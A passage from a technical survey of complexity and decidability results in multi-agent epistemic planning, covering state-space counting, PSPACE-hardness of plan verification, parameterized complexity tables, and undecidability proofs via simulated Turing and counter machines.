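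N(b + 1) = 2ᵖ · 2^(a·N(b)).

With one atom and two agents, there are 2 classical states. The table below lists the number of epistemic states, with a separate column for S5, where some combinations are impossible.

| Depth | Any relations | S5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 · 2⁴ = 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 · 2⁶⁴ = 2⁶⁵, about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 128 |
| 3 | a number with about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ digits | 2³¹, about 2.1 billion |

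The S5 numbers are smaller because agents always consider the actual world possible and know what they do and do not know. At depth 1, the atom is either true or false, and each of the two agents either knows its value or does not, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. These restrictions only delay the growth, since every further level still adds an exponential.

The growth in S5 requires a second agent. A single S5 agent has no uncertainty about her own knowledge, so nesting statements about what she knows adds no information. With one atom, there are only four possible states at every depth from 1 upwards. With two agents, each can be uncertain about the other's knowledge, then about the other's uncertainty, and so on.

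The depth a planner needs depends on the plan, since each action with conditions of depth d can use up d levels of agreement. To be sure of evaluating a goal of depth o correctly after u actions with conditions of depth at most c, the planner must therefore represent the initial state to depth c·u + o. Ten actions with conditions of depth 1 and a goal of depth 1 require depth 11. If all conditions are propositional, c is 0, so representing the initial state to depth o is enough for plans of any length. This is why the coordinated attack tasks are decidable despite their infinite state space.

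N(b) is an upper limit, and a planner may reach only a tiny fraction of these states. In the coordinated attack problem, it reaches one new state per message. But the formula shows why a limit on depth can still leave far too many states to search exhaustively.

### The work in a single update

Applying a STRIPS action takes very little work, but to apply an epistemic action, a planner must evaluate the precondition of every event in every world. If a precondition contains the knowledge operator K, the planner has to follow arrows to other worlds to evaluate it. The planner must then compute the facts in each new world and rebuild every agent's accessibility relation.

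The relations in a Kripke model often take up most of its memory. Bolander and colleagues (2020) bound the size of a model with |W| worlds by |W| + |Ag|·|W|² + |AP|·|W|, where |Ag| is the number of agents and |AP| the number of atoms. For Anne, Bob and their eleven hidden coins, the bound is about 8.4 million entries, and all but about 25,000 of these are possible arrows between worlds. A classical state for the same coins takes 11 bits. In S5, a planner can save most of this memory by giving each world a group number for each agent instead of listing the arrows, but it still has to process all 2,048 worlds.

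Contraction takes extra computation. The usual algorithm starts by grouping worlds that have the same facts. It then splits any group in which only some worlds have a given agent's arrow into a particular group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. The chain of twelve worlds takes five rounds of splitting before every world is in its own group, which shows that no worlds can be merged.

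Each of these steps is tractable by itself. If the whole Kripke model is available, checking a formula takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. But after a series of updates, the model may be exponentially larger than the task description.

### Checking a plan is already PSPACE-hard

Plan verification means deciding whether a given sequence of actions leads from the initial state to the goal. In classical planning, a program can do this in polynomial time by applying the actions one after another. Applying epistemic actions this way can take exponential time and memory.

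In *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013) studied a more general problem called DEL model checking, which is to decide whether a formula is true in a given epistemic state. The formula may contain event models, as in "after Anne secretly looks, Bob believes that she does not know". They proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which surprised them because the problem is in P if the only actions are public announcements. A public announcement has a single event, so it can delete worlds but never adds any.

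Their hardness proof relied on formulas that leave open which of several actions takes place, whereas a plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Two groups independently showed that the problem is also hard for fixed sequences. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, proved that plan verification is PSPACE-hard even if all preconditions are propositional and no action changes any facts. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even when all relations are equivalence relations.

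Both proofs start from quantified Boolean formulas, such as "there is a value of x₁ such that, for all values of x₂, x₁ or x₂ is true". This formula is true because setting x₁ to true satisfies it for either value of x₂. If it began "for all values of x₁" instead, it would be false, because both variables could be false. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

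For a formula with m variables, van de Pol and colleagues construct a plan of m actions, each with only two events. There is a single atom, y, and there are m + 1 agents: agent a and agents 1 to m. The worlds form groups that agent a cannot see inside, and each group represents one assignment of truth values. The variable xᵢ is true in a group if the group contains a world where agent i considers y possible. The plan works as follows:

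1. The initial state has one group, in which all the variables are true.
2. Action i has two events, which only agent i confuses. The first copies the whole state. The second also copies it but leaves out the worlds that make xᵢ true, so xᵢ is false in that copy.
3. After all m actions, there are 2ᵐ groups, one for each assignment. Agent i's arrows between groups change only the value of xᵢ.
4. In the goal, "agent i considers it possible that" replaces "there is a value of xᵢ such that", and "agent i knows that" replaces "for all values of xᵢ".

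The example then becomes "agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 knows that x₁ or x₂ is true", with each variable expressed in terms of y. The plan reaches this goal exactly when the quantified formula is true. With 20 variables, the plan has 20 actions, but the final state has 1,048,576 groups, which contraction cannot merge because they represent different assignments.

The construction by Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber uses no facts, and it needs only one agent because that agent's relation is not an equivalence relation. Successive actions build a binary decision tree. Each level of branching sets the value of one variable, and chains of worlds of different lengths record the values. In both proofs, the complexity comes from the arrows between worlds rather than from complicated facts.

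An algorithm can verify a plan in polynomial memory only if it avoids writing out the final state. Each world in that state is an initial world followed by one event per action, so the algorithm can name it in little space. It then works backwards through the plan to check whether the world exists and what is true there. It evaluates "agent i knows" by trying every possible name one at a time, reusing the same memory. Like Bylander's search for classical plans, this method saves memory but can take a great deal of time.

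Verifying an epistemic plan is therefore as hard as deciding whether a classical task has a plan, since both problems are PSPACE-complete. When plans are limited to polynomial length, classical planning is only NP-complete, because an algorithm can guess a plan and check it in polynomial time. An epistemic plan of that length is just as easy to guess, but checking it may not be possible in polynomial time. Both steps still need only polynomial memory, so epistemic planning with this limit is in PSPACE and is decidable.

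### Which limits make verification tractable

Van de Pol and colleagues investigated which features of a task make verification difficult, which PSPACE-hardness alone does not show. They used parameterized complexity, which measures running time in terms of both the input size n and a parameter k, such as the number of agents. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) multiplied by a polynomial in n, where f may grow extremely fast but depends only on k. If k is small, such an algorithm may be practical even for large inputs.

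They considered seven parameters: the number of agents, the number of atoms, the number of actions in the plan (u), the maximum number of events per action (e), the size of the preconditions, and the size and modal depth of the goal. Limiting e and u is enough to make the problem tractable. The final state can be at most eᵘ times as large as the initial one, so constructing it and checking the goal takes at most eᵘ times a polynomial in the input size.

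Limiting only the number of events per action or only the length of the plan is not enough, even together with several other parameters. Van de Pol and colleagues show how a long plan whose actions each have few events can solve the satisfiability problem for propositional formulas, which is NP-complete. The first actions create one world for each assignment of truth values. The next ones go through the formula clause by clause and record in an extra atom whether each assignment has satisfied every clause so far. The formula is satisfiable exactly when this atom is true in some world at the end.

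A short plan whose actions may have many events can search a graph for k vertices of k different colours that are all connected to each other. The actions create worlds for all the ways of picking one vertex of each colour, and the goal checks whether the vertices in any of these choices are all connected. This graph problem is complete for the class W[1], so most researchers believe it is not fixed-parameter tractable.

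The table shows the main results. Each "no" holds only under the assumption in the last column.

| What is limited | Is verification fixed-parameter tractable? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Events per action, actions in the plan | yes | none |
| Agents, atoms, actions in the plan, depth of the actions' conditions, depth of the goal | yes | none |
| Agents, events per action, size of preconditions, size and depth of the goal | no | P ≠ NP |
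| Atoms, events per action, size of preconditions, size and depth of the goal | no | P ≠ NP |
| Agents, atoms, events per action, size and depth of the goal | no | P ≠ NP |
| Agents, actions in the plan, size of preconditions, size and depth of the goal | no | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Atoms, actions in the plan, size of preconditions, depth of the goal | no | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Agents, atoms, actions in the plan, size and depth of the goal | no | FPT ≠ W[1] |

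The second row comes from Bolander and Lequen, who settled the 14 of the 128 combinations that van de Pol and colleagues had left open. Most turned out to be intractable, but verification is tractable when all five parameters in the second row are limited. This is because the planner needs to represent states only to depth c·u + o and, by the counting formula, the number of states that differ at this depth depends only on those five parameters. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* extends the result from checking a plan to finding one. Bolander (2023), in *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots*, notes that even verification is intractable if any of the five limits is missing.

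Part of this conclusion depends on the assumption that FPT and W[1] differ, which is at least as strong as P ≠ NP. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that if the two classes were equal, there would be a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three variables per clause. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no such algorithm exists, was therefore evidence that they differ. In October 2026, OpenAI published such an algorithm, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. This removes one reason to believe that FPT and W[1] differ, but it does not prove them equal, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences. It also does not affect the PSPACE-hardness of verification or the results that assume only P ≠ NP.

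In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018), van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik concluded that the depth of the statement to be checked is not a source of intractability in theory of mind, the human capacity to reason about what others think. Many cognitive scientists had suspected that beliefs about beliefs about beliefs make such reasoning intractable. However, verification is already NP-hard for statements of depth 1, so limiting depth alone does not help. According to the complete classification, limiting the depth of the goal does make an intractable problem tractable if the other four parameters in the second row of the table are also limited.

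Bolander, Burigana and Montali suggest that limits on the number of agents, the number of atoms and the depth of reasoning may be realistic in many applications. But the counting formula gives only a very weak guarantee, even when these limits are small. With one atom, two agents, two actions with conditions of depth 1 and a goal of depth 1, the required depth is 3, and without restrictions on the relations the number of possible states has about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ digits. The bound based on events and actions is far more useful for short plans. If every action has two events, a plan of two actions makes the state at most four times as large, and a plan of ten actions makes it at most 1,024 times as large. For fifty actions the factor is about 10¹⁵, so a planner must rely on contraction or on preconditions that rule out most of the new worlds.

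## The first undecidability proofs, 2011 to 2013

In 2011, Bolander and Andersen proved that the plan existence problem is decidable for a single agent whose knowledge obeys S5, but undecidable for three or more agents.

### Why planning for one agent is decidable

Bolander and Andersen started from a general textbook definition of planning, in which a task has a set of states, a set of actions and a function that gives the result of each action in each state. In their version, the states are epistemic states, the actions are epistemic actions and the function is the product update. STRIPS-style planning is then the special case in which every state has one world, every action has one event and all preconditions are propositional.

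They also took the planning agent's own point of view, designating every world she considers possible while planning. Suppose she wants a closed box to be empty and does not know whether it is full. Opening it leads to a state with two worlds, "full" and "empty". Both are designated because she cannot yet say which she will find, and no arrow connects them because she will be able to tell them apart once she has looked. Her next action, emptying the box, has one event for each case. It removes the contents if the box is full and changes nothing if it is empty. The same facts then hold in both worlds, so contraction merges them. The plan "open, then empty" works in either case and needs no branches.

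With one S5 agent, contraction merges any two worlds in the same group that have the same facts, as it does in a belief state. A contracted state with one actual world is therefore a set of valuations (assignments of truth values to the atoms), with one marked as actual. For p atoms, there are 2ᵖ choices for the actual valuation, and each of the other 2ᵖ − 1 may or may not be in the set. This gives 2ᵖ · 2^(2ᵖ − 1) states, or 4 for one atom, 32 for two and 524,288 for four. If the planner designates several worlds, a state may contain several groups, as it does after the agent opens the box. Contraction also merges identical groups, so the number of states is still finite.

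With one agent, a breadth-first search that contracts each new state and skips those it has already seen eventually runs out of states. If it has not reached the goal by then, no plan exists. This argument fails with a second agent, because two worlds with the same facts can then differ in where the other agent's arrows lead.

### Simulating a Turing machine

Bolander and Andersen proved the multi-agent case undecidable by reducing the halting problem to it. They translated each Turing machine into a planning task that has a plan exactly if the machine halts. An algorithm for plan existence could therefore decide for every Turing machine whether it halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

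The hardness proofs by Bylander and Rintanen also simulate Turing machines, but only with tapes of limited length. With several agents, a world's position in a chain can distinguish it from others with the same facts, and actions can always add another world to the chain, so the tape can grow without limit while the number of atoms stays fixed.

A chain of worlds represents a configuration of the machine, with one world for each tape square used so far. Each world has an atom for the symbol in its square. The arrows alternate between two agents, i and j, so that i confuses the first square with the second, j confuses the second with the third, and so on. If all the arrows belonged to i, the squares would form a single group and their order would be lost. The world for the square under the machine's head has two further atoms. One names the machine's internal state, and the other, rᵢ or rⱼ,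 records whether i's or j's arrow leads to the square on the right. The initial epistemic state has a single world, for one blank square.

An instruction of the machine becomes an action. Take the instruction "in state q, if the symbol is 1, write 0, move right and change to state s". If the marker is rᵢ, the action has four events:

| Event | Where it applies | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every square except the current one and its right neighbour | nothing |
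| 2 | the current square | replaces 1 by 0 and removes q and rᵢ |
| 3 | the right neighbour, if there is one | adds s and rⱼ |
| 4 | the current square, if it has no right neighbour | makes a second copy of it that is blank and has s and rⱼ |

The preconditions use knowledge to find the right neighbour, which is the world where q is false but agent i considers q possible. If i knows q at the current square, there is no right neighbour, and the action has to create one.

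Suppose the tape contains 0, 1, 1 and the head is on the last square. Event 1 copies the first two worlds. Event 2 copies the third and changes its symbol to 0. Event 3 applies to no world, and event 4 adds a fourth world. The resulting chain represents 0, 1, 0 and a blank, with the head on the blank square and the machine in state s. Since i's arrow now leads back to the left, the new marker is rⱼ. The next instruction needs a version of its action with i and j swapped, so the planning task contains both versions of every action.

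The goal is for the machine's halting state to appear in some world of the chain. That world may be any number of arrows away, so no fixed nesting of what i and j know can express the goal. Bolander and Andersen give two solutions. One allows common knowledge in the goal and requires that it is not common knowledge that the machine is still running. The other adds a third agent, k, who cannot tell the worlds in the chain apart. The goal is then that k considers it possible that the machine has halted.

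This left open the case of two agents without common knowledge. In a talk on these results, *Epistemic and doxastic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, Bolander added that planning is undecidable even with one agent if the arrows need not form an equivalence relation.

At most one action is applicable at a time in these tasks, because the machine is deterministic. Each action adds at most one world, so a program can check a proposed plan in time polynomial in the plan's length. A chain that can keep growing and actions that can compute with it are therefore enough for undecidability, even without a choice between actions or exponential growth of epistemic states.

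### Removing all factual change

The 2011 proof uses postconditions to write symbols on the tape, which might suggest that planning becomes decidable if actions can change only what agents know. Aucher and Bolander (2013), in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, proved that it does not. They also settled the open case, by showing that two S5 agents are enough without common knowledge. Their results cover six logics and hold if there are at least two atoms:

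| Logic | Condition on the arrows | One agent | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | none | undecidable | undecidable |
| KT | reflexive | undecidable | undecidable |
| K4 | transitive | undecidable | undecidable |
| K45 | transitive and Euclidean | decidable | undecidable |
| S4 | reflexive and transitive | undecidable | undecidable |
| S5 | reflexive, transitive and Euclidean | decidable | undecidable |

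For one agent, decidability depends on the Euclidean property, which corresponds to negative introspection. S4 does not require this property, so an S4 agent's arrows can lead from one world to another without leading back, and a chain of worlds can have a direction even with only one agent.

In K45, a logic often used for belief, the agent may be wrong about the facts but is never wrong or uncertain about her own beliefs. All the worlds she considers possible have arrows to the same set of worlds. After contraction, the state consists of the actual valuation and the set of valuations she considers possible, which need not include the actual one. There are 2ᵖ · 2^(2ᵖ) such states, or 8 for a single atom, so the search again terminates. Aucher and Bolander express this in terms of formulas, stating that every K45 formula for one agent is equivalent to one of modal depth at most 1.

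The result for two S5 agents matters most for multi-agent planning because it holds for the smallest possible group and under the strictest of these assumptions about knowledge.

Aucher and Bolander also concluded that DEL model checking is undecidable if formulas can include an operator meaning "after any number of these actions". A single formula can then express that some sequence of actions leads to the goal, so checking that formula amounts to deciding whether a plan exists. Without this operator, the formula specifies how many actions take place, and model checking is PSPACE-complete.

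### Counting with chains of worlds

Without postconditions, an action cannot overwrite a symbol, but it can still change the length of a chain by copying or deleting worlds, so the length can serve as a counter. *Epistemic Planning* (Bolander 2019) introduces this idea with the coordinated attack problem. Each message makes the chain one world longer, and an action with preconditions of depth 1 can make it one world shorter. The action deletes the last world, where general a will not attack, and makes the attack false in the world before it, which becomes the new end. This action still changes a fact, but Aucher and Bolander's chains grow and shrink without changing any facts.

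Their proof simulates a two-counter machine instead of a Turing machine. Such a machine has a program with numbered lines and two counters, each of which holds a natural number. It can add 1 to a counter, jump to another line, or test whether a counter is zero. If the counter is zero, the test jumps to a given line, and otherwise it subtracts 1 and moves on to the next line. Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that the halting problem is undecidable even for these machines. The following program adds the second counter to the first:

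- Line 0: if counter 2 is zero, jump to line 3; otherwise subtract 1 from it.
- Line 1: add 1 to counter 1.
- Line 2: jump to line 0.
- Line 3: halt.

A configuration consists of the current line and the values of the two counters. If the program starts in configuration (0, 0, 3), it moves to (1, 0, 2), then to (2, 1, 2), and so on until it halts in (3, 3, 0) after ten steps. In the undecidability proof, the machine starts with both counters at zero, but its program can first increment them to any required values.

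Aucher and Bolander stored all three numbers of a configuration as chain lengths. Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber (2016), in *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning*, kept chains for the counters but gave each program line a world of its own. Bolander and colleagues describe this version, which needs only one agent, with no condition on her arrows. In the state for (1, 0, 2), no atom is true in the actual world, which has arrows to the worlds of three zones:

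| Zone | Worlds | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter, at line 1 | L₀, L₁, L₂ and L₃, one per line, and a flag | from each L to itself, and from L₁ to the flag |
| Counter 1, with value 0 | x₀ and a marker | from x₀ to itself and to the marker |
| Counter 2, with value 2 | y₀, y₁, y₂ and a marker | from y₀ to itself, to its marker and to y₁, and from y₁ to y₂ |

The actual world has arrows to all four L worlds, to x₀ and to y₀. The flag marks which line comes next. A counter with value n has a chain of n + 1 worlds, and its marker shows where the chain starts. Each line has its own atom, which is true in its L world and, if that line comes next, in the flag. Each chain has an atom that is true in all its worlds, and each marker has an atom too. The state has 12 worlds, including the actual world.

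Line 1 of the program adds 1 to counter 1 and goes to line 2. The corresponding action has one event that copies the actual world and a group of events for each zone.

The update moves the flag from L₁ to L₂. The event for line 1 requires that the atom of line 1 be true and that the agent consider a world without outgoing arrows possible. A formula can express the second condition because in a world without outgoing arrows the agent vacuously "knows" everything, even a contradiction. L₁ satisfies the precondition because it has an arrow to the flag. The flag has no outgoing arrows, so it fails the precondition and disappears. Line 2 has two events that require only the atom of line 2, so the update makes two copies of L₂. The first event has an arrow to the second, and L₂ has an arrow to itself, so the product update puts an arrow from the first copy to the second. The second event has no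 outgoing arrows, so its copy of L₂ has none and becomes the new flag. L₀ and L₃ stay as they are.

Two events for counter 1, A and B, lengthen the chain. They apply to any world of the chain with an arrow to the marker. Only x₀ has one, so the update produces the copies (x₀, A) and (x₀, B). Event A has arrows to itself, to B and to the event that copies the marker, so (x₀, A) has arrows to itself, to (x₀, B) and to the marker, as the first world of a chain should. Event B has no arrow to itself or to the marker's event, so (x₀, B) becomes an ordinary second world. Another event copies any remaining worlds of the chain, and an arrow from B to this event attaches them behind (x₀, B).

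**Keeping counter 2.** One event copies the three y worlds and another copies their marker, with all their arrows.

The new state has 13 worlds. The flag is at line 2, counter 1 has a chain of two worlds, and counter 2 still has a chain of three, so the state represents (2, 1, 2). Every atom keeps its truth value in the copied worlds. To subtract 1, Aucher and Bolander's action leaves out the last world of a chain. For the test in line 0, they use two actions, one for when the counter is zero and one for when it is not.

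The goal requires the flag to be at line 3 and all four L worlds to still be present. The second condition prevents the planner from executing lines out of order. If the planner applied the action for line 1 while the flag was at line 0, L₁ would have no arrow to the flag and would disappear. No later action could restore L₁, because actions without postconditions cannot make its atom true in another world.

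The increment needs preconditions of depth at most 2, whereas in Aucher and Bolander's version the required depth grows with the number of program lines. Achilleos proved in 2026 that depth 1 is enough.

In S5 every arrow also runs back, so a chain cannot have one-way arrows. For two S5 agents, Aucher and Bolander therefore replace each world of a chain with a three-world model. Both agents' arrows link these worlds, and an extra atom is true in just one of them. The pattern repeats along the chain and gives it a direction. A counter with value 2 takes nine worlds instead of three. The extended version (2023) of *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* reproduces this construction, again without postconditions.

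### What undecidability does and does not rule out

A breadth-first search still finds a plan for any of these tasks that has one. Bolander and Andersen argue that this can be enough in practice, since a planner inside a larger system would usually have a time limit anyway. That is reasonable if the system can do without a plan when the search doesn't find one in time. But when the search times out, the user cannot tell whether the task has no plan or only a long one. This matters if the user wants to confirm that no plan exists. For example, the father might want to make sure that no sequence of messages his family could send would reveal the present to his daughter.

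No method can correctly identify every task that has no plan. For example, a machine could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The corresponding planning task has a plan exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, is false. A planner that identified every unsolvable task could therefore settle this conjecture and any other that a computer could refute by finding a counterexample.

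A planner can still prove some tasks unsolvable, for example by exhaustively searching a finite state space. But any method that never gives a wrong answer must fail to recognise infinitely many unsolvable tasks. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them as a list, and plan existence would be decidable.

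## Actions with only propositional conditions, 2013 to 2018

Plan existence is decidable for any number of agents if the preconditions and postconditions of all actions mention only facts, so that no action can depend on what an agent knows. Planning tasks of this kind make up the class T(0, 0). Their actions can still move things in secret, mislead agents and add possible worlds without limit, as in the coordinated attack problem, and their goals can contain knowledge nested to any depth.

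### Why only finitely many states matter

Yu, Wen and Liu (2013), in *Multi-agent Epistemic Explanatory Diagnosis via Reasoning about Actions*, proved this while studying diagnosis, the task of finding a sequence of actions that explains an observation. Formally, diagnosis is a planning task with the observation as its goal. In their example, Ann keeps a watch in her drawer of a desk she shares with Bob and Carl. While she is away from the office, Bob or Carl can move the watch from her drawer to the top of the desk, put it back, or move it from the top of the desk into his own drawer. When Ann returns, the observation to explain is that the watch was not in her drawer although she believed it was. One explanation is that Bob put the watch on the desk and then in his drawer.

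The proof relies on depth-b bisimulation. Propositional conditions have depth 0, so two states that match to depth b still match to depth b after any number of updates.

To see why, take two worlds w and w′ that match to depth b. The same facts hold in both, so an event e applies to both or to neither, and it changes the same facts in each. For the new worlds (w, e) and (w′, e) to match to depth b, their arrows must match too. Suppose agent i has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f). Then i had arrows from w to v and from e to f. Since w and w′ match, i also had an arrow from w′ to some world v′ that matches v to depth b − 1. The precondition of f mentions only facts and holds in v, so it holds in v′ too. The world (v′, f) therefore exists, and i has an arrow to it from (w′, e). The same reasoning applies to (v, f) and (v′, f), one level down. With a precondition of depth 1, this argument would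 fail at the lowest level, where the two worlds may share only their facts and f might apply to just one of them.

By the counting formula, only finitely many states differ at depth b, so a breadth-first search that skips every state matching an earlier one to depth b must stop. In the coordinated attack task whose goal is the capture of the messenger, the goal has depth 0, and after two messages the messenger is back with general a. The search has then reached every state that differs at depth 0, which shows that there is no plan.

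The number of reachable states is often far below the limit. The watch example has four atoms, three agents and a goal of depth 1, which allows 2⁵² states, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. The search reaches only four, one for each place the watch can be, because Bob and Carl always know where it is and Ann always believes it is in her drawer.

Yu and colleagues exclude goals of common knowledge from this theorem because common knowledge has no fixed depth, so the argument does not work for any b.

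### An automaton that accepts exactly the plans

*Automata Techniques for Epistemic Protocol Synthesis* (Aucher, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014) gives a second proof, which also produces a finite description of all the plans for a task. After n updates, every world consists of an initial world followed by n events. This sequence, called a history, can be treated as a word whose letters are worlds and events. A finite automaton, which reads a word letter by letter and has finitely many internal states, can check whether a word is a history. It only has to track which atoms are currently true, since they determine which events can come next and what those events change. For p atoms, 2ᵖ + 1 states are enough, including a starting state.

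Bolander and colleagues illustrate the method with a task that has two worlds, two events and one agent. We can read it as a story about a coin under a cup. The coin shows heads in world h and tails in world t, and Anne considers both possible. Event D turns the coin from heads to tails, and event U turns it from tails to heads. Anne notices that somebody is turning the coin but cannot tell D from U. There are two actions, one in which D is the actual event and one in which U is. The automaton for the histories has three states:

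| Current state | Reads h | Reads t | Reads D | Reads U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | heads | tails | – | – |
| heads | – | – | tails | – |
| tails | – | – | – | heads |

A dash means that the word is rejected. The automaton accepts h, hD, hDU, hDUD and so on, and also t, tU, tUD and so on. If h is the actual world, the planner can carry out exactly the sequences of actions in the histories that start with h. If the goal is for the coin to show tails, the plans are D, DUD, DUDUD and so on. There are infinitely many, but an automaton can recognise them by accepting only words that start with h and lead to the state "tails".

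Goals about knowledge require comparing histories. By the definition of the product update, Anne considers history y possible in history x exactly when the two have the same length and she has an arrow from each letter of x to the letter in the same position in y. Another automaton can check this by reading x and y side by side. "Anne knows that the coin shows tails" then becomes a first-order formula about histories: for every history y that Anne considers possible in x, the coin shows tails at the end of y.

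An algorithm can translate such a formula into an automaton piece by piece. For "and", it combines two automata into one that accepts the words both accept. For "not", it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the words the original rejects. For "there is a history y", it builds an automaton that reads x and guesses y at the same time. "For every y" needs no further construction, because it means there is no y for which the statement fails.

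In the coin task, there are exactly two histories of each length, and the coin shows heads at the end of one of them. Anne considers both possible, so she never knows that the coin shows tails. The automaton for this goal therefore accepts no word. An algorithm can detect this by checking whether any accepting state is reachable from the start, and then report that no plan exists.

Unlike a search, the plan automaton also shows whether a task has infinitely many plans. A planner can use it to find a shortest plan or, if actions have weights, one with the lowest total weight. Aucher and colleagues extended the method to infinite sequences of actions and to goals about how knowledge changes over time. For example, a family might want to keep exchanging messages for ever without the daughter learning about her present. This more general problem is decidable too. Bolander and colleagues summarise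 a stronger result from 2018, in which Douéneau-Tabot, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber gave an algorithm for a more expressive logic, whose formulas can also quantify over sets of histories that lie on a single branch.

### The complexity of T(0, 0)

Both proofs show that the plan existence problem for goals of depth n is in (n + 1)-EXPTIME. In the proof by bisimulation, the number of states that differ at depth n is a tower of n + 1 exponentials. In the automata proof, the first exponential comes from the combinations of atoms. Each level of knowledge in the goal adds another, because an automaton that guesses y has to be replaced by one that keeps track of every state the guess could have led to. An automaton with 5 states can grow to 2⁵ = 32 states in this way, and then to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Since the goal can have any depth, no fixed tower of exponentials is an upper bound for the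 whole class.

This does not prove that the class is non-elementary, because a better algorithm might exist. In the results table of *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (2015), Bolander and colleagues describe the problem as "in NON-ELEMENTARY", an upper bound based on the best algorithm they knew of. Fabiano (2019), in *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, cites their results but omits the word "in", which turns the upper bound into a claim of hardness. The 2020 overview by Bolander and colleagues lists the class only as decidable.

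The theorem and corollary in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) give only an upper bound on the running time of planning with reasoning depth b. The abstract calls the problem "(b + 1)-EXPTIME complete", which would also require a proof of hardness. When b = 0, the goal and all conditions are propositional, so only the facts in the actual world matter, and the task is a classical one with effects that depend on the current state. Such tasks are in PSPACE. If they were also EXPTIME-hard, PSPACE would equal EXPTIME, which hardly anyone expects.

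The bound can also be lowered for deeper goals. For a goal of depth 1, a planner only has to store the facts in the actual world and the set of valuations that each agent considers possible, which takes exponential memory. As in conformant planning, the planner can guess one action at a time, so the problem is in EXPSPACE, which lies inside 2-EXPTIME. For a goal of depth n, this method needs a tower of n exponentials in memory, instead of a tower of n + 1 exponentials in time.

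For depth 1, this improved bound is exact. Conformant planning, in which a fixed sequence of actions must work for every possible initial state, is EXPSPACE-hard by Rintanen's theorem. We can translate it into T(0, 0) with one agent. The first actions set the unknown atoms to true or false without the agent seeing which, so she considers every initial state possible. The remaining actions are those of the conformant task, with an extra atom that becomes true in any world where a precondition fails. The goal is for the agent to know that the original goal holds and that no precondition has failed.

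Like conformant planning, planning in T(0, 0) is therefore provably harder than classical planning. None of the works discussed here proves that the difficulty keeps rising with each additional level of knowledge in the goal, so they leave open whether the class is non-elementary.

### Removing postconditions

Planning becomes much easier if actions also have no postconditions, as in T(0, −1). *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* suggests applications in games such as Cluedo, where players gather information about a fixed set of hidden cards, and in secure communication, where the goal specifies who may learn what.

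In T(0, −1), the order of actions makes no difference. Suppose the planner applies action α and then action β. The world (w, e, f) exists if w satisfies the preconditions of both e and f, since e does not change any facts that f depends on. In the opposite order, the world (w, f, e) exists under the same condition. In either order, an agent has an arrow between two such worlds if she has one in each of the three positions. The two final states therefore differ only in the names of their worlds.

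For example, suppose the goal is for Anne and Bob both to know a secret without either knowing that the other knows it. Telling each of them privately achieves this, whoever hears the secret first. With postconditions, order matters, since switching a lamp on and then off leaves it off, and the reverse leaves it on. Order also matters when preconditions mention knowledge. Anne can truthfully announce before looking at a coin that she does not know which side is up, but not after looking.

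A plan in T(0, −1) is thus just a list of how many times to use each action. Tomasz Sadzik proved in 2006 that for a goal of depth d, no action α has to occur more than |α|ᵈ times, where |α| is the number of its events.

Applying α k times has the same effect as applying one larger action whose events are sequences of k events of α. A sequence can occur in a world if the preconditions of all its events hold there, so repeating an event adds no new condition. But repetition can change what agents consider possible. Suppose α occurs twice, the actual event is e both times, and an agent cannot tell e from f or g. She considers it possible that f happened once and g once, which requires a world that satisfies the preconditions of both. If α occurs only once, she considers f possible and g possible, but not both together.

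If an action α has occurred more than |α|ᵈ times, the planner can leave out one use of it without affecting a goal of depth d. Following an agent's arrow takes each copy of the actual event to one of at most |α| events, so more than |α|ᵈ⁻¹ copies must reach the same event. After d arrows, at least two copies of some event remain. One of them is redundant, because the truth of the goal depends only on what can be reached within d arrows.

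Bolander and colleagues used this limit in 2015 to prove that planning in T(0, −1) is in EXPSPACE. Their algorithm guesses how often to use each action and then verifies the plan. Verification takes memory polynomial in the length of the plan, which can be exponential in the size of the task. For example, an action with three events may have to occur up to 3²⁰ times, or about 3.5 billion, for a goal of depth 20.

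In 2016, Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber reduced the bound to PSPACE with an algorithm that stores how many times each action occurs instead of listing the whole plan. A count of 3.5 billion fits into 32 bits, while a list of 3.5 billion actions would take gigabytes. As Bolander and colleagues explain, the order of events does not matter, so the algorithm can also represent worlds by tuples of numbers instead of long sequences of events. It then needs only polynomial memory to check the goal.

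Planning in T(0, −1) is also PSPACE-hard, so it is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. Its actions have no postconditions, so all the difficulty comes from what the agents know about the facts and about each other. Classical planning without postconditions would be trivial, since no action would change anything.

### Trees, chains and single events

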